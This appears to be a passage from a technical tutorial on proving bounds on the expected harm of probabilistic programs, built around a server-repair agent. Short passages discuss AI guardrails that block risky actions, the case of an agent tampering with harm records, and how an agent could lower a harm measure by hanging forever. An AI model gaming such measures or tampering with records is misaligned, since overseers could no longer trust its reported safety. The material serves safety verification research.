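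Showing that one policy is worse than another also requires a lower bound. The upper bounds of 0.02 for the original repair agent and 0.01 for the cautious one do not show which is safer, but a lower bound above 0.01 for the original would show that it is worse. Requirements about success, such as "the repair succeeds with probability at least 0.99", are also lower bounds. Hark and colleagues add that a very large lower bound on a program's running time can show that the program is vulnerable to a denial-of-service attack.

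Unrolling gives valid lower bounds, but for the repair agent they never reach 0.02. Kaminski gives a rule that does reach this limit, but it requires finding one formula that covers every row of the unrolling and then taking its limit. Park induction avoids this work for upper bounds, so one might try reversing its inequality to prove lower bounds.

### The mirrored rule and why it fails

Reversing the inequality in the rule for upper bounds does not give a sound rule for lower bounds, because $I \le \Phi(I)$ can hold in every state even when $I$ is not a lower bound on the loop's pre-expectation. Hark and colleagues give the counterexample `while true: skip`. Here $\Phi$ leaves every function unchanged, so the constant 1 satisfies the inequality, but the pre-expectation in this case is the probability of stopping, which is 0.

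The rule also fails for loops that stop with probability 1. Let a variable `k` count the repair agent's attempts, starting from 0, and take

$$I = \text{harm} + [\text{pending}] \cdot (0.02 + 2^k).$$

One pass raises `k` by 1, adds 0.01 units of harm on average and ends half of the pending repairs. The reserve before the pass is therefore $0.01 + \tfrac12 (0.02 + 2^{k+1}) = 0.02 + 2^k$, the same as the original reserve. The mirrored rule would wrongly give a lower bound of 1.02 on the agent's expected harm, which is actually 0.02.

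The extra term works like a gambler's scheme of doubling the stake after every loss. After $n$ attempts, the repair is still pending with probability $2^{-n}$, and the term then equals $2^n$, so its average is always 1. But the term disappears when a run finishes, and runs finish with probability 1. Applying $\Phi$ repeatedly to $I$ leads upwards to a solution of the loop's equation, but not necessarily to the least solution, which is wp.

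### Conditions that make it sound

Hark and colleagues show that the mirrored rule becomes valid under any one of three sets of conditions. All three require that the loop body itself stop with probability 1 and that $I$ and the post-expectation $f$ be finite.

| Condition on the loop | Condition on $I$ | Does the false bound meet both? |
|---|---|---|
| From each starting state, the number of passes has a maximum. | $I$ stays finite however often one applies $\Phi$. | No. There is no limit on the number of attempts. |
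| The expected number of passes is finite. | $I$ equals $f$ where the loop has stopped, $\Phi(I)$ is finite, and the expected size of the change in $I$ per pass is at most some constant. | No. The change has no constant limit. |
| The loop stops with probability 1. | Both $I$ and $f$ have a constant upper limit. | No. Neither `harm` nor $2^k$ has one. |

The second row is the one designed for loops like the repair agent, which needs two attempts on average. The false bound fails that row's conditions only because its changes are too large. It falls by about $2^k$ after a success and rises by about the same amount after a failure. The average absolute change in a pass is $2^k + 0.01$, which eventually exceeds any constant as $k$ grows.

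Without the extra term, $I = \text{harm} + 0.02 \cdot [\text{pending}]$ changes by only 0.0198 on average, so it meets every condition in the second row. It is therefore both an upper and a lower bound, and the agent's expected harm is exactly 0.02. The cautious agent's expected harm is at most 0.01, so the original agent's is higher by at least 0.01.

For expected running times, Hark and colleagues need no separate condition on the number of passes, because if that number is infinite on average, so is the running time, and any finite lower bound holds. They use this version to prove that the coupon collector with $N$ kinds of coupon has an expected running time of at least $N \cdot (1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N)$.

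*Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points* (Kura, Unno and Tsukada, 2025) gives a newer rule that also covers loops that may run forever. The rule starts from an upper bound $U$ proved by Park induction and requires a finite function $R$ that is at least $U$ where the loop has stopped and, elsewhere, at least $U$ plus the average of $R$ after one more pass. If such an $R$ exists, the loop's equation has only one solution below $U$, and every $I \le U$ that passes the mirrored test is a lower bound.

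For the repair agent with $U = \text{harm} + 0.02 \cdot [\text{pending}]$, a suitable $R$ is $3 \cdot \text{harm} + 0.08$ while the repair is pending and `harm` once it is done. If $U$ included the $2^k$ term, no $R$ would work, because $R$ must be at least the average value of $U$ summed over all remaining passes, and the extra term adds 1 to that sum at every pass.

Kura and colleagues apply the rule to a walk that goes down by 1 with probability 1/3 and up by 1 with probability 2/3, stopping at zero. This could model a backlog of faults where each fix is more likely to create a new fault than to clear an old one. The chance of ever clearing a backlog of 1 is 1/2. The mirrored test accepts 1 as a lower bound, which is too high, and the conditions in the table do not apply because the walk may never stop. With $U = (1/2)^x$ for a backlog of $x$, the new rule proves the exact value of 1/2.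 The rule cannot prove directly that an expected harm is infinite. For some loops that stop with probability 1 but take infinitely long on average, it also cannot prove the exact value, though it can get arbitrarily close.

### Giving endless runs full credit

There is a transformer for which the mirrored rule holds without any of these conditions. Kaminski defines the *weakest liberal pre-expectation*, wlp, for post-expectations with values between 0 and 1. For a program without nondeterminism it is

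$$\mathrm{wlp}(C, f) = \mathrm{wp}(C, f) + \text{the probability that } C \text{ never stops}.$$

An endless run thus counts as 1. For a loop, wlp is the *greatest* fixed point of $\Phi$ among functions with values up to 1, and any such function $I$ with $I \le \Phi(I)$ is a lower bound on wlp. If the program stops with probability 1, the added probability is 0 and the two transformers agree, which gives another proof of the last row of the table. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses a liberal transformer in the same way to get lower bounds for programs with several objectives at once.

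A safety specification needs wlp when waiting forever is acceptable. Suppose the repair agent must ask an operator for permission, and with probability 1/10 nobody answers and it waits forever. Otherwise it goes ahead, and finishes without harm with probability 99/101. The probability that it stops without doing harm is about 0.88, so the agent would fail a requirement of 0.95 stated with wp because it sometimes waits. With wlp, the runs that wait forever also count, so the probability is about 0.98 and the agent passes.

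If $f$ marks bad outcomes instead of good ones, the same credit makes the specification stricter. For the event that `harm` is at least 1, wp gives about 0.018 and wlp about 0.118, because wlp counts every endless wait as an occurrence of that event. The wlp figure is appropriate if an unrepaired server is as bad as a disconnected customer.

The credit that wlp gives an endless run does not depend on what happens during the run. For the loop that adds 1 to `harm` forever, the wlp of "no harm in the final state" is 1, the highest possible value. The lenient use of wlp is therefore safe only with a proof that the endless runs are harmless, such as a bound on the probability of ever doing harm, expressed through reward statements.

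## Unknown surroundings

The proofs so far assume that the repair agent's surroundings are known, including the 1/100 chance of harm per attempt. Suppose the people deploying the agent have narrowed this rate to two values, 0.01 and 0.03, but cannot tell which is right. A repair still takes two attempts on average, so its expected harm is 0.02 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The number to use in a specification depends on why the rate is uncertain.

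### Chance, prior and choice

The simplest case is *known chance*. For example, the rate may be 0.03 when the server is busy and 0.01 when it is quiet, and the operators may know from long experience that each attempt has an even chance of finding the server busy, regardless of earlier attempts. The program then needs one more coin flip inside the loop. The average rate is 0.02 per attempt, so the expected harm is 0.04.

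In another case the rate is the same for every attempt but unknown, and the operators consider both values equally likely. They have a *prior* over models, which is a probability for each candidate description of the surroundings. The coin flip moves from the loop body to the first line of the program, and the expected harm is again ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.06 = 0.04.

The two programs differ in how much one can learn from an attempt. With the prior, if the first attempt does harm, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate from 1/2 to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 3/4. If the repair is still pending, the expected remaining harm then rises from 0.04 to 0.05, whereas with the busy server it stays at 0.04. The prior also makes the 0.04 harder to interpret, since neither candidate rate gives an expected harm of 0.04. One can prove a bound of 0.05 for the program with the prior, but that bound is false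 for the actual server if its rate is 0.03.

Finally, the operators may have no basis for a prior, or the rate may depend on something that reacts to the agent, such as an attacker. The choice of rate is then nondeterministic, and one can calculate only a range for the expected harm.

| What is known about the rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has an even chance of 0.01 or 0.03 | 0.04 |
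| One fixed rate, with a half-half prior | 0.04 |
| No probabilities, worst case | 0.06 |
| No probabilities, best case | 0.02 |

### The minimum and the maximum

We carry a post-expectation back over a nondeterministic choice by carrying it back over each option separately and then taking either the minimum or the maximum of the results in each state. The other wp rules and Park induction stay the same.

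Let the environment choose the rate at the start of each attempt. If a pending repair needs a reserve of $c$ after the attempt, the maximising rule gives

$$\max(0.01 + c/2,\; 0.03 + c/2) = 0.03 + c/2$$

before it, and the smallest reserve that passes the test is 0.06. With the minimum in place of the maximum, it is 0.02. An invariant for the maximum has to pass the test under every option, whereas an invariant for the minimum needs only one option to pass in each state.

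McIver and Morgan's calculus usually takes the minimum, which is right for guaranteeing something good, such as "the repair succeeds with probability at least 0.99, whatever the environment does". But an upper bound on harm needs the maximum. The minimum would let the repair agent pass a limit of 0.03, because its expected harm is only 0.02 in one environment.

The standard names make this mistake easier. The literature calls the minimising version *demonic* and the maximising one *angelic*, on the assumption that the post-expectation measures something desirable. When it measures harm, the worst case is the maximum, which is the "angelic" version. Among recent papers, *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) minimises, while *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* maximises. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized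 Nondeterminism* (2024) mentions the angelic variant as the one to use for upper bounds.

A tool that only minimises can still bound the probability of a disaster. The highest probability of ending in disaster is 1 minus the lowest wlp of "no disaster", because wlp counts runs that never end as disaster-free. For the repair agent, the lowest probability of a harmless repair is 97/103, so the probability of any harm is at most 6/103, or about 0.058. This method does not work for an unbounded harm function, because there is no fixed maximum to subtract it from.

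It also matters how often the program makes the choice. Suppose one of two disks is faulty and the agent writes to both, doing one unit of harm when it writes to the faulty one. If the program chooses the faulty disk once, at the start, the harm is always 1. If it chooses afresh at each write, the maximum is 2, because the fault can follow the agent around. That is still a valid upper bound, but a loose one. (For the repair agent both versions give 0.06.)

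A *scheduler* is a rule that makes every open choice in a program, possibly using the history of the run. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points* that some scheduler without memory always attains the minimum. There may be no scheduler that attains the maximum. For example, a fault's damage might grow by one unit for each step it lies dormant, with the environment deciding when it breaks out. Waiting $n$ steps gives $n$ units of harm, and waiting forever gives none. Every scheduler yields a finite harm, but that harm can be arbitrarily large, so the maximising transformer gives infinity.

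The environment may also have infinitely many options, as when the server can be under any load. For this case, *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) shows how to compute the minimum and maximum as explicit formulas for programs with linear arithmetic and no loops.

### Games between agent and environment

Open choices can also belong to the agent. If they all do, the minimum expected harm is what the best policy would achieve, and working backwards through the program to compute this minimum also finds that policy. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) uses this to restrict a program's open choices until every remaining way of choosing meets a given bound. If the program has loops, someone has to supply their invariants.

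One example is a version of the game Nim. Two players take turns removing one, two or three tokens from a table, and whoever takes the last one loses. The opponent moves at random, and the other player's moves are left unspecified. Given a suitable invariant, the method produces a program that wins with probability at least 2/3 for any number of tokens.

When the agent makes some choices and the environment makes others, the calculation takes the minimum over the agent's options and the maximum over the environment's. This makes the program a game between two players with opposite aims. McIver and Morgan study such games in *Results on the quantitative mu-calculus qMu*.

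Suppose the agent can attempt a repair by restarting or by reinstalling, each with success probability 1/2, and the harm rate depends on which part of the server is under load:

| | Disk under load | Network under load |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Reinstall | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If the agent commits first and the load can respond, the rate is 0.03 per attempt whatever the agent does, and the expected harm is 0.06. If the load comes first and the agent can see it, the agent always picks the safer method and the expected harm is 0.02. If the load comes first and the agent flips a fair coin to pick a method, the rate averages 0.02 under either load and the expected harm is 0.04.

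If the agent instead flips its coin before the environment chooses the load, the answer goes back up to 0.06, even if the coin is internal to the agent and nothing in the environment could detect it.

### A coin the environment cannot see

The problem is easier to see in a smaller program that flips a fair coin and then has the environment guess the result. A correct guess causes one unit of harm.

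```
coin := 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
guess := 0 or 1, chosen by the environment
if guess = coin: harm := harm + 1; otherwise: skip
```

Before the last line, the value is $\text{harm} + [\text{guess} = \text{coin}]$. The maximising rule then picks the better guess *in each state*. A state includes the value of `coin`, so the rule always picks the guess that matches the coin, and the value becomes $\text{harm} + 1$. Averaging over the coin flip leaves this value unchanged, so the maximum expected harm is 1. An adversary that has not seen the coin can cause an expected harm of at most 1/2.

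We can fix the problem in this program by swapping the first two lines. The guess then comes before the flip, so each guess is worth 1/2 and the maximum is also 1/2. Batz, Biskup and colleagues do the same for the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant looks for a prize behind one of three curtains. Before their program places the prize, the contestant chooses a first curtain and decides whether to switch later. The maximum probability of winning is then 2/3, which is correct.

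Giving the environment too much information only loosens an upper bound on harm, because an adversary that sees the coin can do whatever one that doesn't see it can, but giving the agent too much information makes the bound wrong. If the agent made the guess, the minimum would be 0, because the agent would always pick the wrong value. The calculation would falsely imply that a harmless policy exists, when no policy that works without seeing the coin does better than 1/2.

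Reordering the program's lines no longer works when information arrives gradually. An agent that reads a noisy sensor between actions knows something about the hidden state, but not everything, so no single place in the program is right for its choices.

### Beliefs in place of states

Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, present a programming language for this situation, called pBLIMP, together with a wp calculus. The program cannot branch on a hidden variable, which rules out the trick of looking at the coin. Instead it keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over what the hidden variables might be. Three statements work on it:

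- `sample` gives a hidden variable a random value, and updates the belief without revealing the value.
- `observe` reveals a variable. The program splits into one branch per possible value, and Bayes' rule updates the belief in each branch.
- `infer` branches on the belief itself, for example on whether a fault has probability above 0.7.

An expectation in this calculus is a function of the belief state, not the state. The rule for `observe` averages the post-expectation over the possible observations, evaluating it at the updated belief for each one.

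The repair agent with a half-half prior fits this well. Let $b$ be the current probability that the rate is 0.03, and suppose the agent observes whether each attempt did harm. The reserve for a pending repair is $0.02 + 0.04b$. An attempt does $0.01 + 0.02b$ units of harm on average. Half of all repairs stay pending and $b$ is unchanged on average, so the expected reserve after the attempt is also $0.01 + 0.02b$. The expected harm and the expected reserve add up to the original reserve, so the test holds. At $b = 1/2$ the reserve is 0.04, and after one harmful attempt it is 0.05, as before. The agent could use `infer` to hand the repair to an engineer when $b$ passes 0.7.

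In Gürtler and Kaminski's example, a patient is sick with probability 0.9. Each round of medicine cures the disease with probability 1/4, and a test gives the right answer 95% of the time. The program continues treatment until the probability of sickness is at most some threshold $q$. The invariant is $q$ during treatment and the current probability of sickness after discharge, which proves that the probability of discharging a sick patient is at most $q$. The proof barely uses the figures for the medicine and the test. It relies on a theorem that the belief state is accurate, meaning that among runs ending with a given belief state, the hidden variables follow exactly that distribution. The theorem holds only within the program's model, so if the real test is right only 80% of the time, the belief state is wrong and the bound no longer applies to real patients.

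The drawback is that expectations become more complicated. A single hidden coin has two values but infinitely many belief states, one for each probability between 0 and 1. Gürtler and Kaminski give a grammar of formulas that is closed under the wp rules, but only for programs without loops. Distributions have to be discrete, people have to find the invariants by hand, and there is no automatic implementation yet. The language also has no nondeterministic choice, so one can show that any particular guessing strategy for the hidden coin scores 1/2, but not state the bound for all strategies at once.

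### Adversaries as unknown code

A bound can cover all strategies if the adversary is unknown code that has no access to the secret. Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Elton*, a program logic intended mainly for cryptography. One of their examples draws a secret from $N + 1$ equally likely numbers, runs the unknown code, and compares its answer with the secret. They prove that the two match with probability at most $1/(N+1)$. When $N = 1$, this is the hidden coin, and the bound is 1/2.

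The order of events is again the difficulty. In the logic that Elton extends, a proof about a random draw can exclude one value by adding $1/(N+1)$ to the bound on the error probability. The value to exclude is the adversary's guess, which does not exist yet at the time of the draw. Elton therefore lets the proof treat the secret as an *urn* of equally likely values and postpone the draw until the adversary has guessed. A theorem then shows that the same bound holds for the ordinary program, which draws the secret immediately.

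These proofs depend on the restriction on access. In another example, the unknown code may flip a hidden bit again or reverse it any number of times, and the bit is still fair at the end. If the code could also read the bit, it could reverse it whenever it was false, forcing it to be true. The language's type system prevents the code from accessing the bit directly.

The Rocq proof assistant has checked all of Elton's proofs. So far the urns hold only uniform distributions over finite sets, and Li and colleagues themselves call the approach "arguably convoluted".

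### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

All of these methods assume a fixed description of the surroundings. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study how far data can narrow down the possible descriptions. The intended application is a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm might be too high.

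Harm here either happens, written $H = 1$, or does not. A *theory* gives probabilities for the observations and, for each proposed action, a probability of harm. Each theory has a prior probability, and its *posterior*, the probability after the data, is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to the data. The set of theories must be finite or countably infinite, and it must include the true theory with a prior above zero.

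Averaging the harm probability over the posterior is not cautious enough. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a vote in a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If the correct member is in the minority, the vote can approve a harmful action. Deferring to the most pessimistic member would be safe, but it would block every action, because a large enough committee always has someone who objects. The bounds therefore use a theory that is both pessimistic and plausible.

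Write $w(\tau)$ for the posterior of a theory $\tau$ and $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm it gives to the proposed action. In the simpler case the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and no two theories agree on all probabilities. Choose the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $w(\tau) \cdot h(\tau)$. Then, with probability 1, there is a number of observations after which

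$$h(\tau^*) \le h(\tilde\tau)$$

always holds, where $\tau^*$ is the true theory. The argument is short. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior and keeps it. The product for $\tilde\tau$ is at least as large as the product for $\tau^*$, and its $w$ is no larger, so its $h$ cannot be smaller.

The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, which matters in practice. If the two theories about the repair agent have harm rates of 0.01 and 0.03 and equal priors, and every attempt is harmless, the rule selects the 0.03 theory for the first 53 attempts and switches to the 0.01 theory at the 54th. But if the true rate is 0.03, there is still a 19% chance of 54 harmless attempts in a row, and the bound would then be too low by a factor of three.

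The general case drops the assumption of independence, which an agent that learns from its own actions would break. Under the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior, $1/w(\tau^*)$, is a supermartingale, so it does not rise on average. Since it is also non-negative, it has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever growing by a factor of $1/\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This leads to two bounds.

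The weaker bound is the largest product $w(\tau) \cdot h(\tau)$ divided by $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory. For the repair agent with $\delta = 0.05$ and no data, this is 0.015/0.025 = 0.6 per attempt, which is useless when the rate is 0.03 or below under both theories.

The stronger bound uses a shortlist, which ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory is on the shortlist at all times. The highest harm probability that any theory on the list assigns to an action is then an upper bound on the true one, for every action at every step. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, the repair agent's bound starts at 0.03 and takes 191 harmless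 attempts in a row to fall to 0.01.

The size of $\alpha$ thus sets a trade-off, which Bengio and colleagues tested in a small simulation. An agent chooses among ten slot machines with unknown average payouts, and a machine that pays out more than a certain amount explodes and ends the episode. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the posterior.

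Another problem is that one theory may predict when harm *happens* and another when the system *records* harm. The two agree on all observations until the recording first fails, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. A small enough $\alpha$ will very probably keep both on the shortlist until then. If tampering with the records is harm under the true theory, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt.

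The bounds also assume exact posteriors, which are infeasible to compute for large sets of theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) comes closer to covering trained systems. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a harmful event too far above their level when the system abstains. (Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$.) The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that exceeds a human-set limit even with this guardrail.

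### From a bound per action to a bound per program

A wp proof about one fixed program needs no data and has no failure probability. Its bound covers the total harm of a complete run from every starting state. The bounds of Bengio and colleagues can fail with probability $\delta$, and they cover only the next action. In the slot-machine simulation, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its risk limit was 0.1 per action. If every action has a 0.1 risk of explosion, an episode of 25 actions ends in an explosion with probability 0.93.

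The two kinds of result can be combined by treating the theories on the shortlist as the environment's options in a nondeterministic choice. The maximising rules then convert a rate per attempt into a total. With both rates on the list, the repair agent's expected harm is at most 0.06. If the higher rate is removed, the bound falls to 0.02, but this lower bound depends on the data. If the true rate is 0.03 and a lucky streak has removed it from the list, the expected harm is still 0.06.

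The failure probability $\delta$ accounts for such streaks, but not for the possibility that the true theory is not on the list. If the true rate were 0.05, the agent's expected harm would be 0.1, which is above every bound in this example. Writing down a set of theories that contains the true one is itself a hard problem.

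## What an average leaves out

Suppose one way of repairing a server does 1 unit of harm with probability 0.02, and another does 1,000 units with probability 0.00002. Both have an expected harm of 0.02, so they meet exactly the same bounds on expected harm. This would be true even if there were no uncertainty about the surroundings and every probability in the program were exactly right. To distinguish the two methods, a specification has to bound something other than expected harm.

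### The worst one per cent of cases

A common measure of tail risk is the *value at risk*, the smallest $q$ such that a run's harm is at most $q$ with probability at least 0.99. Bounding it needs no new method, because "the value at risk is at most $q$" means the same as "harm exceeds $q$ with probability at most 0.01". But by this measure the disaster-prone repair method is safer than the first one. Its value at risk is 0, because its disasters happen in fewer than one run in a hundred, while the first method's is 1.

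The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, also depends on how bad the bad cases are. It is the average harm over the worst 1% of cases, or some other chosen fraction. For the first method, every case in the worst 1% has one unit of harm, so the CVaR is 1. For the second, the worst 1% consists of all the disasters and some harmless runs, so the CVaR is 0.00002 × 1,000 / 0.01 = 2.

CVaR is not the plain average of any post-expectation. A post-expectation assigns a value to one final state at a time, and whether a run belongs to the worst 1% depends on all the other runs. Upper bounds on CVaR are still provable, with a trick. For any threshold $t$,

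$$\mathrm{CVaR} \le t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(h - t,\, 0)]}{0.01}.$$

Harm $h$ is never more than $t$ plus the excess $\max(h - t, 0)$, so the average harm in the worst 1% of cases is at most $t$ plus their average excess. That average excess is these cases' contribution to the overall expected excess, divided by 0.01. Since the excess is never negative, their contribution is at most $\mathbb{E}[\max(h - t, 0)]$. The average harm in the worst 1% of cases is therefore at most $t + \mathbb{E}[\max(h - t, 0)]/0.01$.

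An ordinary wp calculation gives the expected excess, so the prover only has to supply a good $t$. The value at risk is always a best choice. With that $t$, all cases in the worst 1% have at least $t$ units of harm and no other case has any excess, so both steps of the argument become equalities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the exact version, in which CVaR is the optimum over all thresholds, though its formula is for rewards, so the signs are reversed. As the chosen fraction shrinks from 100% towards zero, CVaR moves from the mean to the worst case.

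With $t = 0$, the bound is 2 for both repair methods. With $t = 1$, it is 1 for the first and 2.998 for the second. The bound for $t = 0$ is the expected harm divided by 0.01, so a proof that expected harm is at most 0.02 also shows that the CVaR is at most 2. The disaster-prone method has a CVaR of exactly 2.

For the repair agent, $t = 1$ is best. Once the agent has done one unit of harm, all further harm is excess, and a pending repair needs the usual reserve of 0.02. Before that it needs a reserve $e$ with

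$$e = 0.01 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 0.02 + 0.99 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot e,$$

which gives $e = 1/5050$. The agent's CVaR is therefore 1 + (1/5050)/0.01, or about 1.02.

Schröer and Katoen calculate the expected excess for a similar loop, in which a web server repeats a one-second database call until it succeeds. If each call succeeds with probability $p$, the running time exceeds a budget of $N$ seconds by $(1-p)^N/p$ seconds on average. They compare a server with $p = 1/2$ to one that first spends half a second setting up a cache, which raises $p$ to 2/3. Both take 2 seconds on average. Putting their formula into the CVaR bound gives about 8.6 seconds for the worst 1% of requests without the cache and 6.1 seconds with it.

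This method also works when the environment makes some of the choices. The maximising rules bound the expected excess under every scheduler, so a single value of $t$ gives a CVaR bound for all of them.

### Variance needs a bound from each side

The variance of harm is $\mathbb{E}[h^2] - (\mathbb{E}[h])^2$. The first term, the *second moment*, is the average of an ordinary post-expectation. For the repair agent, the invariant is

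$$\text{harm}^2 + [\text{pending}] \cdot (0.04 \cdot \text{harm} + 0.0204).$$

The reserve now depends on `harm`, because an extra unit adds more to its square when `harm` is already above zero. At the start the invariant is 0.0204, so the variance is 0.0204 − 0.02² = 0.02.

An upper bound on the variance requires an upper bound on the second moment and a *lower* bound on the mean. For loops, proving the lower bound involves checking side conditions. In the Caesar verifier, the two bounds are separate tasks because each unit of verification is for proving either an upper or a lower bound (*Caesar*, 2026).

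The lower bound on the mean hardly matters for the repair agent, because the mean is so small. It matters a great deal in an example from *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2020). A walker starts at 0 and has to reach a point $d$. Each step's length is uniformly random between −1 and 2, and the program counts the steps. The expected number of steps is between $2d$ and $2d + 4$, and the second moment is at most $4d^2 + 22d + 28$. Subtracting the square of the lower bound gives a variance of at most $22d + 28$. For $d = 100$ this is 2,228, while the second moment alone would give a bound of 42,228.

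Wang and colleagues use these figures to bound the probability that the walk takes at least $4d$ steps. For $d = 100$, the mean alone gives a bound of 0.51, and the second moment gives 0.26. Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the chance of exceeding the mean by a given amount, gives about 0.05. As $d$ grows, the first two bounds approach 1/2 and 1/4, and the third approaches zero.

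Their tool finds such bounds automatically. It assumes that each bound is a polynomial in the program's variables and uses linear programming to find the coefficients. The second moment after a step depends on the first moment before it, since $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$, so the tool has to track all the moments together. For some kinds of loop, the tool in *Polar* (2026) derives exact formulas for the moments after $n$ passes.

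Variance does separate the two repair methods, at about 0.02 against 20. As a safety measure, though, it counts deviations below the average as well as above it, so an agent that usually does a lot of harm and occasionally does none has a high variance because of its good runs. Variance also ignores the size of the average, so an agent that always does 1,000 units of harm has a variance of zero.

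### Benefits that offset harm

Suppose a finished repair has a benefit worth 0.05 units of harm, and we want to bound the *net harm*, `harm − 0.05 · done`. Net harm can be negative, but the definition of an expectation doesn't allow negative values. When benefits have an upper limit, as here, we can add that limit before the calculation and subtract it afterwards. Net harm plus 0.05 is never negative, and its average for the repair agent is 0.02, so the expected net harm is −0.03. Subtracting the full 0.05 is correct only because the agent stops with probability 1.

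If benefits have no limit, the average may not exist. *A Weakest Pre–Expectation Semantics for Mixed–Sign Expectations* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2017) discusses a program that flips a fair coin until it lands heads, with an outcome worth $(-2)^x$ after $x$ flips. If we take positive values as harm and negative ones as benefit, the terms of the average are −1, +1, −1, +1, …. Expected harm and expected benefit are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. Dividing each outcome by $x$ does not solve the problem. The terms become −1, 1/2, −1/3, …, which add up to about −0.69 in that order, but adding them in a different order can give any total, and the outcomes of a random choice have no natural order.

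Kozen's 1985 logic already allowed signed functions, but most of its rules for loops did not. Kaminski and Katoen's calculus carries a pair of functions $(f, g)$ backwards through the program, where $f$ is signed and $g$ is at least $|f|$ everywhere. The result for $f$ is valid only in starting states where the result for $g$ is finite.

Loops need a new argument, because unrolling no longer gives a rising sequence of values when a later pass can bring the total down. Kaminski and Katoen write $f$ as $(|f| + f) - |f|$, a difference of two non-negative functions. To prove an upper bound on the expected value of $f$, one then needs

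- a finite upper bound for $g$,
- an upper bound for $|f| + f$, and
- a lower bound for $|f|$, to subtract from the previous one.

In one of their examples, an operation adds 1 to a balance, then flips a coin until it lands heads, subtracting 3 for each tails. The rule proves that the balance falls by at least 2 on average. The expected absolute change is 3, which is finite, so the result is valid.

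Net harm is expressible whenever harm and benefit both have finite averages. Harm measured against a baseline can also be positive or negative, so the same conditions apply. A bound on net harm alone would let an agent lose a database if it made enough good repairs to offset the loss, so a cautious specification would also bound harm separately.

### Harm given that something happened

How much harm does the repair agent do in the runs that take at least ten attempts? We can put this question into the program by counting the attempts in `tries` and ending with the statement `observe tries ≥ 10`. The statement discards every run that violates the condition and rescales the probabilities of the rest. (In the language pBLIMP, the same word has a different meaning, and reveals a hidden variable.)

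Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues (2015), in *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming*, extend the wp rules to such programs. Working backwards over `observe G` multiplies the expectation by $[G]$, so discarded runs add nothing. What is left is the permitted runs' contribution to the average over *all* runs. To turn this into an average over permitted runs only, one divides by their probability:

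$$\text{conditional expected harm} = \frac{\mathrm{wp}(C, h)}{\mathrm{wlp}(C, 1)}.$$

The repair agent needs ten or more attempts with probability 1/512. Such a run starts with nine failed attempts and takes two more on average, so its expected harm is 11 × 0.01 = 0.11. The numerator is 0.11/512 and the denominator is 1/512, which gives the same 0.11.

To bound the ratio from above, one needs an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator. *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs via a Dependent Refinement Type System* (2024) computes the two parts separately for this reason. Signed expectations offer another way. As long as the condition $A$ has a positive probability and the averages are finite, "expected harm given $A$ is at most $b$" is equivalent to

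$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h - b) \cdot [A]\big] \le 0.$$

The denominator uses wlp, so it includes the probability of endless runs that violate no observation. An agent can therefore lower this ratio by hanging, just as it can lower its expected final harm. The ratio can also be undefined. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, a loop stops only when a coin flip sets x to 0, but the loop body ends with an observation that x is 1. The only run that satisfies every observation never ends and has probability 0, so the ratio is 0/0.

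Nondeterminism causes a more serious problem. Jansen and colleagues prove that no set of rules can calculate conditional expected values statement by statement for programs that have both observations and choices with no assigned probabilities. Suppose the environment can either do 3 units of harm or make the program discard the run. Doing the harm gives the higher conditional average if the other runs average 1 unit, but discarding the run does if they average 5. The worst choice therefore depends on parts of the program that a backward calculation has not reached yet. Fixing $b$ in advance and using the signed inequality avoids this, at least for programs without loops, because the value of each choice then doesn't depend on the other runs.

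Conditional harm can also be misleading about overall risk. The 0.11 for long repairs is more than five times the agent's overall expected harm, but these repairs contribute only about 1% of that overall figure. If the condition is the disaster itself, the disaster-prone method has a conditional expected harm of 1,000, and this would not change if disasters were a million times rarer. A conditional bound is most useful to someone who knows that the condition holds, such as an operator who has just watched nine attempts fail. Otherwise, it needs to be reported with the probability of the condition.

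### Is expected value the right measure for catastrophes?

The classic defence of expected value is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, that person ranks gambles by the expected value of *some* function of the outcome. On this view, people who think the disaster-prone method is worse should change the harm function rather than the averaging. If they count the disaster as 5,000 units instead of 1,000, its expected harm rises to 0.1.

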